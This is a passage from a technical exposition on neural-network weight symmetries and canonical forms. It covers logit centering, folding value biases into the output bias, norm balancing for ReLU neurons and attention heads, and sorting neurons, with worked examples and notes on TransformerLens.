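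Centering changes the individual logits, their mean and log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). It doesn't change the probabilities, the differences between logits, the ranking of tokens or the cross-entropy loss. The log-probability of token i, zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), stays the same because both terms change by the same amount. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checks this numerically, together with a change of basis, for 100 equivalent versions of a random 10-class output layer. Over 1,000 inputs, the largest difference in any probability was 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

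TransformerLens centers W_U by default when it loads a model, so the logits of a loaded GPT-2 don't match those of the original. A test of whether the model loaded correctly should compare log-probabilities. Text generation can also differ if a sampling rule uses the raw logits. The common repetition penalty, for instance, divides positive logits by a factor and multiplies negative ones by it, so adding a constant to every logit changes its effect.

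*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) left this symmetry out of its analysis because it involves at most one degree of freedom. That count is right for the bias alone, but the shift can also depend linearly on the input, which gives d + 1 degrees of freedom, or 769 for a GPT-2 Small unembedding with a bias.

In a LayerNorm model, W_U has two kinds of redundant mean. Because W_U is a reading matrix, the final LayerNorm makes the mean of each token's column irrelevant, and softmax does the same for the mean of each row, which is taken over the vocabulary. The two means can be subtracted in either order because the subtractions act on different sides of the matrix.

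### A three-token example

Suppose a model with a three-token vocabulary has logits (2, 1, 0) before one more component adds its contribution.

| The component adds | Norm | Resulting probabilities | Contribution after centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (5, 5, 5) | 8.66 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1.41 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | (1, 0, −1) |
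| (6, 5, 4) | 8.77 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | (1, 0, −1) |

The component that adds (5, 5, 5) to the logits has no effect on the probabilities, even though its raw contribution is about six times as large as that of the component that adds (1, 0, −1). The last two rows have the same effect on the probabilities although their raw contributions look very different, and centering makes those contributions equal.

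*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) centered logits for this reason. Self-repair occurs when later components of a model compensate for the removal of an earlier one. Without centering, a rise in the correct token's logit might only be part of a rise in all logits. Centering also meant the experiments couldn't detect components that respond by shifting every logit equally.

The shift does not change centered logits, and the output probabilities determine them completely. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves that each set of positive probabilities corresponds to exactly one mean-zero logit vector, which is log p minus its mean. Someone without access to the weights can therefore compute centered logits from a full list of log-probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses this because commercial interfaces typically return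 log-probabilities rather than logits.

### Why trained unembeddings have a nonzero mean

Cross-entropy training with plain gradient descent never changes the mean column ū of an untied unembedding. For one prediction, the gradient for token i's column is xᵀ(pᵢ − yᵢ), where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 otherwise. The probabilities pᵢ and the targets yᵢ each sum to one, so the column gradients sum to zero.

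Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. After this rescaling, the steps no longer sum to zero, so ū drifts. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) cites earlier work that traced the common shift of trained embeddings to this part of Adam. The vocabulary mean therefore comes mostly from the optimizer.

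The drift can still cause problems during training, because computers store large numbers less precisely. Stollenwerk and colleagues give the example of one logit at 128.5 and ten at 128. The first token's probability should be 0.142, but the 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds its logit to 128, which lowers the probability to 0.091. After centering, the logits are about 0.45 and −0.05, which bfloat16 can store much more accurately.

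Stollenwerk and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean output embedding after every training step. They trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates and measured how far the loss rose, on average, above its value at the best rate. For the largest model with an untied unembedding, the average rise was 0.412 without any correction and 0.061 with centering.

A more common remedy is z-loss, which adds a penalty λ(log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))² to the training loss. Kim (2026) proves in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* that this penalty and its gradient change when all logits shift together. For three tokens, the penalty is about 31 times larger for the logits (5, 5, 5) than for (0, 0, 0), although both give the same probabilities. Centering a finished model still preserves its output probabilities exactly, but it would change any further training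 with z-loss.

In a tied model, subtracting ū from every token's vector also changes the vectors that enter the first layer. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so adding ū to every position vector exactly cancels this change. Without learned position vectors, one generally has to untie the embedding and unembedding matrices, as for folding.

This compensation works because GPT-2 uses only the sum of the token and position vectors. In an untied copy, any vector can be subtracted from every position embedding and added to every token embedding without changing that sum. Centering the writing weights doesn't settle the choice of vector, because it only subtracts each row's own mean from that row. Subtracting the average position vector from every row of W_pos and adding it to every row of W_E does settle it.

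### Caps on the logits

Gemma 2 soft-caps each logit z before softmax, replacing it with 30·tanh(z/30), which lies between −30 and 30. The cap compresses large logits more than small ones, so adding the same constant to every logit before the cap changes the differences between them afterward.

If two tokens have logits 30 and 20, the cap changes them to 22.85 and 17.48, which gives odds of about 214 to 1 in favour of the first. Centering first would turn the logits into 5 and −5, and the cap would change those to 4.95 and −4.95. The odds would rise to about 20,000 to 1.

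TransformerLens checks for a soft cap when it loads a pretrained model. If it finds one, it prints a warning and leaves W_U uncentered. This check is in `from_pretrained`, and `load_and_process_state_dict` doesn't repeat it. Anyone who calls `load_and_process_state_dict` directly on a model with a soft cap should turn off the centering of W_U manually.

Subtracting the mean from each input's capped logits still leaves the output probabilities unchanged, because softmax comes after the cap. This subtraction changes the logits the model outputs, and no change to W_U has the same effect.

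### Moving value biases into the output bias

For each token t, an attention head takes a weighted average of the value vectors of the tokens it can attend to. Write aₜₛ for the weight on token s, and xₛ for that token's normalized vector. Head h contributes

Σₛ aₜₛ(xₛW_V,h + b_V,h)W_O,h = Σₛ aₜₛxₛW_V,hW_O,h + (Σₛ aₜₛ)b_V,hW_O,h.

Softmax produces the attention weights, so they sum to one, and the last term is simply b_V,hW_O,h. It's the same for every token and every input. One can therefore set all the value biases to zero and use the output bias

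b_O′ = b_O + Σ_h b_V,hW_O,h.

More generally, adding any vector v to a head's value bias and subtracting vW_O,h from b_O leaves the function unchanged. Moving the whole bias into b_O gives the equivalent set of weights in which each head's contribution depends entirely on the input. Folding adds the LayerNorm shift to the value biases as βW_V,h, so this step also moves that constant into b_O′.

In some models, several heads share one value matrix and one value bias. The formula still holds, but the sum must include the shared bias once per head because each head has its own W_O,h, so TransformerLens repeats the bias. If the model has no output bias, one has to add a bias vector to hold the result.

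Folding the value biases into the output bias doesn't depend on the type of normalization, but it requires attention weights that sum to one. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have value biases and include an extra learned term in the softmax denominator, so the weights on actual tokens sum to less than one. If they sum to 0.8 for one token and 0.5 for another, the value bias contributes 0.8·b_V,hW_O,h and 0.5·b_V,hW_O,h, and no constant output bias can replace both. Dropout on the attention weights also changes their sum, but only during training.

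Llama 3 uses RMSNorm and has no value biases, so centering W_U is the only one of these steps that applies to it. Gemma 2 also uses RMSNorm and has no value biases, and its logit cap rules out centering W_U, so none of the steps applies.

### Mean zero or a reference token

Setting the mean logit to zero is a convention. Statisticians who fit a multinomial regression, which predicts one of several categories with a softmax, often set the coefficients of one reference category to zero instead. The equivalent for a language model is to choose a token r, subtract its column w_r from every column of W_U, and subtract its bias from every entry of b_U. The logit of token r is then always zero, and the logit of any other token i is log(pᵢ/p_r), its log-odds relative to r.

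Both conventions are special cases of subtracting a weighted mean W_Uq from every column of W_U, where q gives each token a fixed weight and the weights sum to one. Equal weights give the mean-zero convention, and putting all the weight on one token gives the reference-token convention. Any such q gives a valid canonical form, because adding a vector u to every column also adds u to the weighted mean, and the subtraction cancels it. Weighting tokens by how often they occur would keep rare tokens, which make up most of a vocabulary, from dominating the mean.

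One can't extend the rule to make the logits equal the log-probabilities. That would require subtracting log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is not a linear function of x, so no fixed change to W_U and b_U can do it.

All of these rules turn (5, 5, 5) into (0, 0, 0), but they give different sizes to contributions that matter. For example, centering leaves (1, 0, −1) unchanged, while using the third token as the reference turns it into (2, 1, 0) and using the first turns it into (0, −1, −2).

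The difference is much larger with a real vocabulary. Suppose a component raises only the reference token's logit, by 3, in a model with 50,257 tokens. Under the reference-token rule, the component appears to lower each of the other 50,256 logits by 3, and its contribution has norm 673. Under the mean-zero rule, it raises the reference token's logit by almost exactly 3 and lowers each of the others by 0.00006, so the norm is close to 3. The mean-zero rule also gives the W_U with the smallest norm in the orbit, and it doesn't require choosing a reference token.

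A reference token is better than the mean for comparing models whose vocabularies differ, as long as both contain that token. The mean depends on every column of W_U, including columns with no real token. The models of Stollenwerk and colleagues, for example, have 50,304 columns for a tokenizer with 50,257 tokens. Deleting the 47 spare columns would generally shift every centered logit, but it wouldn't change the log-odds between any two remaining tokens.

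## Balancing the norms of paired weights

Balancing makes the norms of a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights equal. This determines how the neuron's strength is split between them, which folding and centering don't do. Balancing also works for attention heads and gated feed-forward layers, but not for the GELU neurons in models such as GPT-2.

### One ReLU neuron

Suppose a hidden neuron has incoming weights w_in (a column), bias b and outgoing weights w_out (a row). It adds ReLU(xw_in + b)w_out to the input of the next layer. Multiplying w_in and b by any λ > 0 and dividing w_out by λ leaves this contribution unchanged. The bias must be scaled along with w_in because ReLU acts on the sum xw_in + b, and scaling w_in alone would move the point at which the neuron switches on.

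Balancing sets

λ = √(‖w_out‖/‖w_in‖),

which gives both weight vectors the norm √(‖w_in‖·‖w_out‖). This is also the member of the orbit with the smallest sum of squared weights. To see why, write p for ‖w_in‖ and q for ‖w_out‖. After rescaling by any λ, the sum of squares is

λ²p² + q²/λ² = (λp − q/λ)² + 2pq.

The term 2pq doesn't depend on λ, and the squared term is zero only when λp = q/λ, which is the balancing rule. *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Models* (2022) proves the same result using the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means.

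For example, a neuron with norms 8 and 2 has λ = √(2/8) = 1/2. Balancing makes both norms 4 and reduces the sum of their squares from 68 to 32. Rescaling doesn't change the product pq or the directions of the two weight vectors, so balancing gives every rescaled copy of the neuron the same weights.

Balancing the norms requires deciding whether the bias counts towards the incoming norm. *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (Stock, Graham and colleagues, 2019) rescales biases but leaves them out of the norms. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) treats the incoming weights and bias as one vector. Suppose a neuron has incoming norm 3, bias 4 and outgoing norm 12. Leaving out the bias gives λ = 2, so both weight norms become 6 and the bias becomes 8. Counting it gives λ = √(12/5) ≈ 1.55, so the incoming norm becomes 4.65 and the bias 6.20, and their joint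 norm equals the new outgoing norm of 7.75. Both are valid canonical forms, but networks being compared should use the same one.

### Networks with several hidden layers

In a deeper network, a weight between two hidden neurons is outgoing for the first and incoming for the second. Balancing the first neuron therefore changes the incoming norm of the second. Balancing the second then changes the outgoing norm of the first.

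Stock and colleagues solve this by repeating the balancing step. For hidden layer k, with W_k before it and W_{k+1} after it, one step does the following:

1. Compute the norm of each column of W_k and of the matching row of W_{k+1}.
2. Put √(row norm/column norm) for each neuron on the diagonal of a matrix D.
3. Replace W_k by W_kD, b_k by b_kD and W_{k+1} by D⁻¹W_{k+1}.

The algorithm applies this step to each hidden layer in turn and repeats the cycle until all the scale factors are close to 1. The table tracks this process for a network with one neuron in each of two hidden layers and starting weights of 64, 1 and 1.

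| After | Weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 64, 1, 1 | 4,098 |
| Balancing neuron 1 | 8, 8, 1 | 129 |
| Balancing neuron 2 | 8, 2.83, 2.83 | 80 |
| Second cycle | 4.76, 3.67, 3.67 | 49.5 |
| Third cycle | 4.18, 3.91, 3.91 | 48.1 |
| Limit | 4, 4, 4 | 48 |

Stock and colleagues prove that the algorithm always converges to the same point, provided that every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight. Each step minimizes the total sum of squares over one layer's scale factors, so the total never rises. To show that there is only one minimum, they write each neuron's scale factor as e^u. A weight w from neuron i to neuron j then contributes

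w²·exp(2(u_j − u_i))

to the total. This is a convex function of the u's. The sum is strictly convex because the network's inputs and outputs have fixed scales, which rules out shifting all the u's together. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum. Its derivative with respect to u_j is 2(‖w_in‖² − ‖w_out‖²) for neuron j, so the sum of squares reaches its minimum exactly when every neuron is balanced.

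Once the paired weights are balanced, summing their squared norms over a layer shows that W_k and W_{k+1} have the same total norm. All the weight matrices in a fully balanced network without skip connections therefore have equal norms, so layers can't be meaningfully ranked by norm.

Convergence can be slow in deep networks because each step only balances two neighbouring layers. In the example, each cycle cuts the remaining imbalance, measured in logarithms, to a quarter. In a chain of 20 weights, each cycle would eventually remove only about 2.5 percent of the remaining imbalance. It's better to stop when the scale factors are close enough to 1 than after a fixed number of cycles.

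For convolutional layers, one scale factor applies to a whole channel. Skip connections are harder because they add vectors from different layers that must use the same scale. Stock and colleagues handled only networks whose skip connections have learned weights, and used an approximate rule for the scale factors between blocks. Transformers avoid this problem because their feed-forward neurons read from the residual stream and write back to it, so no two hidden neurons share a weight and one balancing step per neuron is enough.

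### Other ways to choose the scale

The sum of squares can also use a different coefficient for each layer. If the squared entries of W_k are multiplied by c_k, the balancing factor for a neuron in layer k is multiplied by (c_{k+1}/c_k)^(1/4). Stock and colleagues tried c_k = 1/(number of entries in W_k), which stops large matrices from dominating the sum.

*Path-conditioned training* (2026) minimizes a different function of the log-scales. Each of the p parameters has a positive number G_ii, which rescaling multiplies by some factor. The function is p times the logarithm of the sum of the rescaled numbers, minus the sum of the logarithms of the factors. Up to an additive constant, this equals p times the logarithm of the ratio of the rescaled numbers' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean, so minimizing it makes the rescaled numbers as equal as possible.

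A simpler rule gives every hidden neuron an incoming norm of 1. Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, start at the first layer and divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by its incoming norm, then multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. Normalizing a layer doesn't change the incoming weights of the previous one, so a single pass is enough. All of the scale ends up in the last layer, so the weights 64, 1 and 1 become 1, 1 and 64.

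Pittorino and colleagues then rescale the whole last layer to a fixed norm. This keeps the highest-scoring class the same but changes the probabilities. For example, halving the logits (2, 1, 0) lowers the first class's probability from 0.67 to 0.51. One has to leave out this step to preserve the full output.

With a single hidden layer, it is easy to convert between the unit-norm and balanced forms. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have norms p and q, the unit-norm rule changes them to 1 and pq, while balancing changes both to √(pq). The two forms differ in how much they emphasize neurons that barely affect the output. If both norms are 0.01, balancing leaves them unchanged, but the unit-norm rule raises the incoming norm to 1, so the neuron counts as much as any other in a distance between first-layer weights.

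The unit-norm rule has practical advantages. It is exact after one pass, and it places each neuron's incoming weights on a sphere, where distances have a simple formula. Pittorino and colleagues use those distances after aligning the networks. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* uses the rule for large numbers of networks because minimizing the sum of squared weights took longer.

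The word "balanced" can be confusing here because *Path-SGD* (2015) uses it for networks in which different neurons have similar incoming norms. The unit-norm rule produces such a network, but equalizing each neuron's incoming and outgoing norms generally doesn't.

### Neurons with zero weights

Both rules divide by a norm, so they can fail when a neuron's incoming or outgoing weights are all zero. In the table, the norm excludes the bias.

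| Zero weights | Balancing | Unit incoming norm |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing only | λ = 0, which erases the incoming weights and bias | Works, and keeps the incoming direction |
| Incoming only | λ is infinite, so a nonzero bias grows without limit | Division by zero |
| Both | λ is undefined | Division by zero |

It's safer to deal with neurons whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero before balancing. If the outgoing weights are zero, the neuron has no effect, so one can set its incoming weights and bias to zero as well. If the incoming weights are zero, the neuron always outputs ReLU(b), so one can add the constant ReLU(b)w_out to the next layer's bias and then set all the neuron's parameters to zero. In a deep network, these changes can leave neurons in neighbouring layers with only zero weights on one side, so one has to repeat the check until nothing changes. Balancing then skips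 the neurons that are entirely zero.

### Why training often ends near balance

Trained networks are often close to balance already. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) explain this in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* using gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They prove that training a ReLU network with gradient flow never changes ‖w_in‖² − ‖w_out‖² for any hidden neuron.

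The law follows from the rescaling freedom. Let g_in and g_out be the gradients of the loss L for a neuron without a bias. Rescaling by λ doesn't change the loss, so its derivative with respect to λ is zero. At λ = 1, this means

⟨w_in, g_in⟩ − ⟨w_out, g_out⟩ = 0,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product. Under gradient flow, each weight vector changes at a rate of minus its gradient, so

d/dt(‖w_in‖² − ‖w_out‖²) = −2⟨w_in, g_in⟩ + 2⟨w_out, g_out⟩ = 0.

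With a bias, the same argument shows that ‖w_in‖² + b² − ‖w_out‖² stays constant.

The law preserves an initial imbalance, but the imbalance matters less as the weights grow. Suppose a neuron starts with an incoming norm of 0.5 and an outgoing norm of 0.1, so their squares differ by 0.24. If the outgoing norm grows to 3, the incoming norm must be √9.24 ≈ 3.04, and the two are almost equal.

Du and colleagues note that common initialization schemes start with small differences between a neuron's squared incoming and outgoing norms. This is less true when neighbouring layers have very different widths. A common scheme for ReLU networks draws each weight with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. If the last hidden layer has 500 neurons and 500 inputs, and the network has 10 outputs, each neuron in that layer starts with a squared incoming norm of about 2 and a squared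 outgoing norm of about 0.04.

Real training takes finite steps, and each step of gradient descent with learning rate η slightly changes the difference between the squared norms of the incoming and outgoing weights, by η²(‖g_in‖² − ‖g_out‖²). If the incoming weights are much larger than the outgoing ones, their gradient is usually much smaller, so this change tends to reduce the imbalance. The conservation law doesn't extend to Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately.

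Weight decay actively reduces the imbalance. Adding the penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ contains all the parameters, changes the equation for a neuron without a bias to

d/dt(‖w_in‖² − ‖w_out‖²) = −2μ(‖w_in‖² − ‖w_out‖²).

The difference therefore shrinks exponentially, but often slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and μ = 0.0001, plain gradient descent takes about 50,000 steps to reduce it to 37 percent of its starting value.

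Any remaining imbalance means training hasn't fully minimized the penalized loss, because balancing would lower the penalty without changing the predictions. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* tested this in 2023 on small image classifiers with 392 parameters. Even with weight decay, none reached the smallest sum of squares in its orbit.

Newer evidence from larger models also shows small imbalances. Kim examined paired attention matrices in eight public checkpoints, including text encoders and vision transformers. Balancing them required scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Since the factor is the square root of the ratio of the norms, one norm was between about 0.70 and 1.16 times the other.

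LoRA adapters are probably an exception. Training usually begins with one of the two matrices at zero and the other at random values, so their norms are unequal from the start.

Balancing a finished network can also change the effect of further training. A neuron with weights 8 and 2 and input 1 has an output of 16. If the target is 15, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.01, one gradient step changes the weights to 7.98 and 1.92 and the output to 15.32. Starting from the balanced weights 4 and 4, one step changes both weights to 3.96 and the output to 15.68.

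Stock and colleagues used this effect to improve training, applying one balancing cycle after every gradient step. In their 2019 ImageNet experiments with an 18-layer network, the method reached 69.70 percent accuracy at batch size 32, compared with 68.01 percent for batch normalization. At batch size 256, batch normalization was slightly better, and balancing gave poor results on a 50-layer network. For analysis, it's enough to balance a copy of the weights and keep the original for further training.

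### GELU neurons and gated units

GELU doesn't allow rescaling because GELU(cz) is not c·GELU(z). For instance, GELU(2) ≈ 1.95, while 2·GELU(1) ≈ 1.68. Balancing a GELU neuron with incoming weight 8 and outgoing weight 2 would change its output for x = 0.1 from 2·GELU(0.8) ≈ 1.26 to 4·GELU(0.4) ≈ 1.05.

The incoming norm of a GELU neuron affects the function it computes. A larger norm makes the neuron switch on more sharply, and at very large norms it behaves almost like a ReLU neuron. GPT-2's feed-forward neurons use GELU, so they should keep the norms that folding and centering give them.

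SwiGLU allows rescaling in one part of the layer. It computes

(SiLU(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up)W_down,

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. For each channel j, one can balance column j of W_up against row j of W_down by the same formula as for a ReLU neuron. The gate weights must stay as they are, because they pass through SiLU.

The up projection is linear, so the scaling factor can also be negative. Multiplying the up column and the down row by −1 changes neither the function nor the norms, so balancing alone allows two results for each channel. A sign rule can select one, for example by requiring the up column's largest entry in absolute value to be positive.

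Balancing should use the folded weights, because folding changes the norm of each up column. Rotating the residual stream preserves the norms of both the up columns and the down rows, so two rotated copies of a model need the same balancing factors. The sign rule above, however, can give different results for the two copies.

### Query–key and value–output pairs

In an attention head, multiplying W_Q and its bias by c and dividing W_K and its bias by c does not change any attention score. Choosing c = √(‖W_K‖/‖W_Q‖) balances the pair by giving the two matrices equal norms. The norm of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The same rule applies to W_V and W_O, with the value bias scaled along with W_V. Kim used this balanced form to make gradient-based rankings of heads agree across rescaled copies of a network.

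However, a single scale factor leaves most of the freedom in a head without rotary embeddings. Its queries and keys can undergo any invertible change of basis, as long as the product M = W_QW_Kᵀ stays the same. A singular value decomposition (SVD) can select one basis. It writes

M = USVᵀ,

where U and V have orthonormal columns, and S is a diagonal matrix of singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. If d_h is the number of coordinates in a query, at most d_h of these values are nonzero, so we keep only the first d_h. The new weights are

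W_Q′ = U√S and W_K′ = V√S.

Column i of each matrix now has norm √σᵢ, so every coordinate of the head is balanced. This choice also gives the smallest possible sum of squares. For any W_Q and W_K with the same product,

Σσᵢ = tr(UᵀW_QW_KᵀV) ≤ ‖W_Q‖·‖W_K‖ ≤ (‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²)/2,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The SVD weights reach this lower bound because each matrix has squared norm Σσᵢ.

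Multiplying both W_Q′ and W_K′ by the same orthogonal matrix changes neither their norms nor their product, so many pairs of weights are equally balanced. The SVD gives one of these pairs, in which the columns of each matrix are orthogonal and sorted by singular value.

Du and colleagues prove a stronger conservation law for consecutive layers with no activation between them. For queries and keys without biases or rotary embeddings, this means that gradient flow conserves the whole matrix W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K. Weight decay shrinks this matrix towards zero, which brings the pair close to the smallest sum of squares, but training leaves the pair's orthogonal basis arbitrary.

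The SVD is not completely unique. If all the singular values are different and nonzero, one can still flip the signs of matching columns in U and V, so the standard form needs a sign rule. If two singular values are equal, one can also apply the same rotation to their two columns in both U and V.

Nearly equal singular values make the result unstable. The matrix with rows (1 + ε, 0) and (0, 1 − ε) has singular vectors along the coordinate axes. The matrix with rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1) has the same singular values, but its singular vectors point along the diagonals. For small ε the two matrices are almost identical, yet their singular vectors differ by 45 degrees. Comparing the space spanned by the columns whose singular values are nearly equal is therefore better than comparing those columns individually.

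TransformerLens offers a similar step as an experimental option, `refactor_factored_attn_matrices`, which is off by default. It splits the singular values evenly between queries and keys, as above. For the other pair, it takes the SVD of W_VW_O and uses

W_V′ = US and W_O′ = Vᵀ,

which puts all the singular values on the value side. The documentation explains that W_O then preserves the norm of the vector it receives, so the norm of the head's output can be read off before W_O is applied. It sees no obvious asymmetry between queries and keys that would justify treating them differently.

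These conventions change the measured norms. If W_VW_O has singular values 4 and 1, an even split gives W_V and W_O a squared norm of 5 each, while the TransformerLens option gives W_V a squared norm of 17 and W_O a squared norm of 2. In GPT-2, where each head has 64 coordinates, the TransformerLens option gives every head's W_O a norm of exactly 8, so that norm can't be used to rank heads.

TransformerLens appends the query and key biases to their weight matrices as an extra row, as if every input had an additional coordinate equal to 1, and takes the SVD of the enlarged product. Without rotary embeddings, the key bias has no effect on attention, so one should set it to zero before taking the SVD. Otherwise, two equivalent heads with different key biases could get different weights.

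### Rotary embeddings and shared heads

The SVD for queries and keys doesn't work with rotary embeddings because it generally mixes coordinates that rotate at different speeds, which changes the attention scores whenever two tokens are at different positions. Bento (2026) shows in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* that the only remaining freedom for each pair of coordinates is one rotation and one positive scale factor. Scaling the whole head is the special case in which all pairs use the same factor. For a head with 128 coordinates, the number of free parameters falls from 16,384 to 128.

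One can still compute a canonical form by treating each pair separately. The first step is to balance the two query columns against the two key columns. The second is to rotate both sets of columns by the same angle so that the query columns are orthogonal, with the longer one first. This leaves a joint sign flip, which a sign rule can settle. If the two query columns have equal length, the angle is also arbitrary. Rotary embeddings don't affect the value–output pair, so its SVD still gives a canonical form.

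Models that normalize queries and keys after computing them need a different rule. Without biases, the normalization cancels the overall scale of W_Q and W_K separately, so one can set each matrix's norm to a fixed value instead of balancing the two.

When several query heads share a key matrix, they must all use the same change of basis. To balance such a group, one stacks its query matrices into a single matrix. If four query matrices of norm 3 share a key matrix of norm 24, the stacked queries have norm √(4 × 9) = 6, and c = √(24/6) = 2. Each query matrix then has norm 6, and both the stack and the key matrix have norm 12.

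The SVD extends in the same way to a value matrix shared by a group of heads. We place the group's output matrices side by side and decompose the product of W_V with this wider matrix. This gives a canonical form for the whole group, but the rows of each head's W_O will generally not line up with the singular vectors of that head's own product W_VW_O. Giving every head its own copy of W_V would allow a separate SVD for each, but this would require storing more weights and changing the architecture.

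## Sorting neurons into a fixed order

Balancing sets the size of each neuron's weights but leaves the neurons in the order training gave them, which carries no information about the function. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* proves that stochastic gradient descent is equally likely to end at any reordering of the same network if the initial weights within each layer are independent and identically distributed. Sorting replaces this arbitrary order with one computed from the weights.

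### Moving a neuron with all its weights

Reordering the hidden neurons with a permutation matrix P changes W₁, b₁ and W₂ to W₁P, b₁P and PᵀW₂, so each neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights move together. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) derives this by inserting P and its transpose between the two layers, where they cancel.

Take a ReLU network with two inputs, one output and three hidden neurons:

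| Neuron | Incoming weights | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | −1 | 1 |
| B | (−2, 4.5) | 2 | 2 |
| C | (3.5, 0) | 0 | 3 |

For the input (1, 1), the neurons output 6, 4.5 and 3.5, and the network outputs 6·1 + 4.5·2 + 3.5·3 = 25.5. Reordering the neurons to B, C, A changes the biases to (2, 0, −1) and the outgoing weights to (2, 3, 1), but the network still outputs 25.5. Reordering W₁ and b₁ but not W₂ changes the output to 29.5.

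In a deeper network, a weight matrix W_k between two hidden layers becomes P_{k−1}ᵀW_kP_k. The network's inputs and outputs keep their order. In a SwiGLU layer, the same permutation applies to the columns of W_gate and W_up and to the rows of W_down.

### Sorting keys

A sorting key is a number computed for each neuron from its weights. Each neuron must keep the same key when the neurons are reordered. Four common keys sort the three neurons above into four different orders.

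| Key | A | B | C | Order, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1 | 2 | 0 | B, C, A |
| Norm of incoming weights | 5 | 4.92 | 3.5 | A, B, C |
| Largest incoming weight | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | B, A, C |
| First incoming weight | 3 | −2 | 3.5 | C, A, B |

The bias is the simplest key. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) orders the biases within each layer so that its search doesn't cover equivalent weights again and again. Two hidden layers of eight neurons each already have 8!² ≈ 1.6 billion equivalent orderings. But many layers have no biases, especially those followed by batch normalization. (Folding the batch normalization creates a bias, which can then serve as the key.)

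The norm of a neuron's input weights doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so one can compute it in every layer of a deep network before sorting anything. Rotating the residual stream also leaves this norm unchanged, along with the bias of a neuron that reads from the stream. The largest weight and the first weight generally change under rotation, so they are poor sorting keys for a transformer whose rotation hasn't been fixed yet.

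*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* proposes sorting neurons by their first weight as a more general method than sorting by bias, because every neuron has a first weight. In a convolutional layer, this is the top-left weight of the kernel's first channel. In a deep network, the order of the previous layer's neurons determines which weight comes first, so one has to sort the layers in sequence, starting from the input. The first weight can also be nearly meaningless. For example, in a fully connected network for handwritten digits, it multiplies the corner pixel, which is almost always black.

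Lexicographic order extends the first-weight key by comparing the second weights if the first are equal, then the third, and so on. It also makes a good tie-breaker for the other keys. Without one, many sorting functions leave tied neurons in their starting order, so two equivalent networks can end up with different canonical forms. In a network with one hidden layer, comparing incoming weights, then biases, then outgoing weights leaves only exact copies tied, and swapping those changes nothing.

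Ties are harder to break in deep networks, because a neuron's outgoing weights have no fixed order until the next layer's neurons are sorted. In *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) construct two networks with weights of 0 and 1 that have the same keys, even after each neuron's key is repeatedly refined using the keys of connected neurons. But the networks' second weight matrices have different ranks, so no reordering turns one network into the other.

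Exact ties are rare among high-precision weights, but Dayan and colleagues find that they become more common under heavy quantization. A 4-bit format has only 16 values, so any layer with more than 16 neurons must contain equal biases. Even bfloat16 has only 128 values between consecutive powers of two, so a layer with thousands of neurons will usually contain some ties.

### Fixing scale and sign before sorting

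Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes all four keys. Halving A's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged, but A's incoming norm falls from 5 to 2.5, and sorting by norm now puts it last instead of first. One therefore has to fix the scale before computing the key. (GELU neurons don't have this problem, since they allow no rescaling.)

The scaling method limits which sort keys are usable. Sorting by incoming norm doesn't work after unit-norm scaling, because every incoming norm is 1. Balanced norms still differ between neurons, so they work as a key. Neurons can also be sorted by a quantity that rescaling doesn't change, such as the product of the incoming and outgoing norms or the bias divided by the incoming norm.

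Tanh neurons require a sign rule instead. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together without changing its contribution. A layer of d such neurons has 2^d equivalent choices of sign. The bias, the largest weight and the first weight all depend on that choice, so one must fix the signs before sorting by any of them.

A simple rule is to make the sum of each neuron's incoming weights positive. In a deep network, one should start at the first layer, because flipping a neuron's sign changes one row of the next weight matrix and so changes the incoming sums of the next layer's neurons.

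The rule does not determine a sign when the sum is zero. Many numerical libraries define the sign of zero as zero, so a program that multiplies the weights by the sign of their sum would set them all to zero. The rule is also unstable when the sum is near zero. Incoming weights of (0.6, −0.59) have a positive sum and stay as they are, but (0.6, −0.61) becomes (−0.6, 0.61). This increases the distance between the two vectors from 0.02 to about 1.70.

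### The procedure in *Sequencing the Neurome*

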